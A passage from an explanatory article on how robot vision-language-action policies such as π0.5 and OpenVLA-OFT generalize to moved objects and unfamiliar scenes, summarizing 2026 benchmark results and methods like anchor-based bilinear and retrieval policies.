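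log π(a | v, ℓ) − log p(a | v)

On a benchmark that looked quite different from the training data, it raised average success from 55.2% to 66.5%.

### The model can locate the object and still miss it

*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that when π0.5 reaches for the wrong place, it has still located the object correctly.

They first swapped the positions of the requested object and another object, then recorded where the gripper closed. Five of the six VLAs almost always went to the place where the requested object had stood in training. The sixth, π0.5, usually did too, but it reached the moved object in 42 of 200 attempts.

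Next they kept the scene the same but asked for a different object in it. Three models, including OpenVLA-OFT, ignored the request and went to the object they had learned to pick up in that scene. The other three, all from the π family, did use the instruction, but only to select a place from training. They mostly went to where the requested object had stood in its own training scenes.

In π0.5, the instruction affects the arm by two routes. The parts of the network that process the image read the object's name and pass on information about its location, and the part that produces the motion also reads the instruction directly. Zhang and colleagues blocked each route in turn and counted how often the arm reached the moved object. For this test, they used a stricter count that excluded cases where the arm might have reached the object by accident.

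| | Reached the moved object, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Unmodified π0.5 | 29 |
| Image route blocked | 0 |
| Direct route blocked | 64 |

The image route therefore led the arm towards the object, while the direct route pulled it back to the memorized place. Blocking the direct route did almost no harm in unchanged scenes, where the arm still reached the object in 199 of 200 attempts. Both routes lead to the same place in those scenes, so testing only on them can't reveal the conflict.

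Zhang and colleagues used this to improve the model without retraining it. Like the policies in Römer and colleagues' tests, π0.5 builds a motion by repeatedly calculating a velocity v, which Zhang and colleagues changed to

v + a × (effect of the image route) − b × (effect of the direct route)

where a and b set the strength of each correction. On one set of tasks with moved objects, success rose from 16.6% to 40.8%. The arm still failed more often than not, but part of the failure had come from the model not using what it could already work out.

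### Wider training and the state of things in late 2026

Fei and colleagues fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 recordings with varied scenes, and its overall success rate on their benchmark rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. The success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% in tests with a changed camera viewpoint, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with a changed starting position for the arm. The same software produced the training and test scenes, so the results are good evidence that wider coverage helps with the kinds of change that people anticipate and include in the training data.

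A broader test from October 2026 shows that the models still need much improvement. In *VLA-GAUGE*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested 12 VLAs on 270 new scenes, with 50 attempts at each. Some scenes used only the kinds of layout, object and instruction found in LIBERO's training data, while others included new kinds. The table gives average success rates in per cent for some of the models.

| | Familiar kinds of scene | Unfamiliar kinds |
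|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 64.1 | 45.5 |
| DeepThinkVLA | 47.2 | 14.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 37.3 | 3.2 |
| SimpleVLA-RL | 12.3 | 0.9 |
| Average of all 12 | 32.9 | 7.2 |

The overall average was 22.3%. SimpleVLA-RL averaged 8.0%, although its developers had reported 99.1% on the standard LIBERO test. Nine of the 12 models never succeeded on unfamiliar tasks that combined several skills.

π0.5 is far ahead of the rest, and without it the average on unfamiliar scenes would be 3.7%. Its size can't be the reason, because it has 3 billion parameters and beat five models with 7 to 9 billion. Xiao and colleagues suggest that its more varied training data may have helped, along with the way it combines high-level decisions with continuous control. The first suggestion fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that π0.5 could locate moved objects before any training on LIBERO, while the earlier π models had largely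 lost that ability. Still, nobody has trained the same model with and without the extra data to check.

The 12 models did much worse when several things changed at once. When the arm started in a different position and its movements were noisy, they kept on average 16.5% of their normal performance. With eight changes, including background, lighting and target size, the average was 2.9%, and even π0.5 kept only 4.9%.

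Xiao and colleagues then fine-tuned π0.5 on the kinds of scene in which every model had failed. Its success rate rose by 72.4 percentage points on six similar held-out scenes. Its robustness score rose by 31.8 points on 11 held-out scenes with combined changes, compared with 10.9 after training on Fei and colleagues' data, which varied one thing at a time. These gains are large, but the tests were small. The gains also depend on someone finding the failures first, which isn't guaranteed when a robot is working in a kitchen.

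### Building in a rule for the difference

Another approach is to change what the model has to predict. Suppose the demonstrations cover cups from 0 to 30 cm along a table, and the new cup is at 40 cm. The new cup is 15 cm beyond one that the demonstrator grasped at 25 cm, and many pairs of demonstrations are 15 cm apart. The demonstrations therefore include both the starting point and the difference, even though none covers a cup at 40 cm.

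*Bilinear Flow Policy* (Jung, Sangeetha and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that picks a demonstrated example, called an anchor, and calculates how the new situation differs from it. The policy then predicts the velocity that shapes the motion as a sum of products. Each product multiplies a number that depends on the anchor by one that depends on the difference.

A single product shows why this helps. The entries in the table below are invented values of a quantity the policy has to predict.

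| | 5 cm further | 15 cm further |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor at 10 cm | 4 | 6 |
| Anchor at 25 cm | 10 | ? |

The three known entries correspond to cups at 15, 25 and 30 cm, which the demonstrations cover. If each entry is the product of one number for its row and one for its column, the missing entry must be 10 × 6 / 4 = 15. An ordinary network has no such constraint and could output any value for that entry.

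In simulation, this policy succeeded on 79% of attempts with goals that weren't in the demonstrations, compared with 30% for an ordinary policy of the same general type and 58% for an earlier method that also used anchors. On two tasks with real robots, it succeeded 50% of the time, compared with 18% for the ordinary policy and 39% for the earlier method. It still succeeded on 97% of attempts with familiar goals in simulation.

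Jung and colleagues prove a limit on the error for new goals, but the proof assumes that the sum of products describes the demonstrator's behaviour well and that the difference is of a kind seen in training. If there were a wall at 35 cm, the rule would send the arm into it. The policy also needs the goal in a compact form, such as the object's position, and can't yet take an instruction or a picture of the goal. The VLAs in the LIBERO tests had to find the object themselves, which is harder.

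*Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning* (Pfeifer, Pronovost and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method that finds several demonstrated states close to the current one, predicts an action from each, and averages the predictions. Each prediction uses the demonstrated state, the action the demonstrator took there, and the difference between that state and the current one. When a real robot had to screw a leg onto a small table, it succeeded 92% of the time with this method and 44% with behaviour cloning.

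Pfeifer and colleagues also examined six runs in which behaviour cloning failed and their method succeeded. In every run, when the two methods began to perform differently, the state was less likely than 99% of the training states, but its differences from nearby demonstrations were still familiar in size and direction. This supports the explanation, at least for states just outside the data.

Pure lookup may be good enough for picking up a cup but useless for keeping a robot on its feet. In their tests on a simulated hopping robot, copying the action from the closest recorded state scored 712, against 2,314 for behaviour cloning and 3,546 for their method.

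### Is a replayed motion cautious?

A policy that replays demonstrated motions can look cautious because it is unlikely to swing the arm wildly in a way nobody has shown it. If its outputs were all close copies of 30 grasps, a program that searched them for the highest score would also have few distinct options.

But repeating a familiar movement, like falling back on an average answer, can still allow actions that are wrong for the situation. A robot may close its gripper on empty air, or pick up soup when asked for salad dressing, which no demonstrator would do.

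The harm depends on what is now where the object used to be. If the gripper closes on air, the robot wastes a few seconds. If it closes on a wine glass, the glass breaks, and if it closes on someone's hand, it could injure them, even if the arm moves exactly as it did in the demonstrations.

Replaying a demonstrated motion would be cautious if the motion were a safe response, such as drawing the arm back and waiting. Engineers could record demonstrations of that response in unusual scenes, much as developers can teach a language model to answer "I don't know" to questions beyond its knowledge. The 30 demonstrations that He and colleagues used were all grasps, so their policy had no such response to replay.

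ALT avoids this by keeping the fallback separate from the recorded motions. But like other detectors that measure similarity, it could miss a small change, such as one bottle missing from a crowded table, and the arm would still reach for the bottle.
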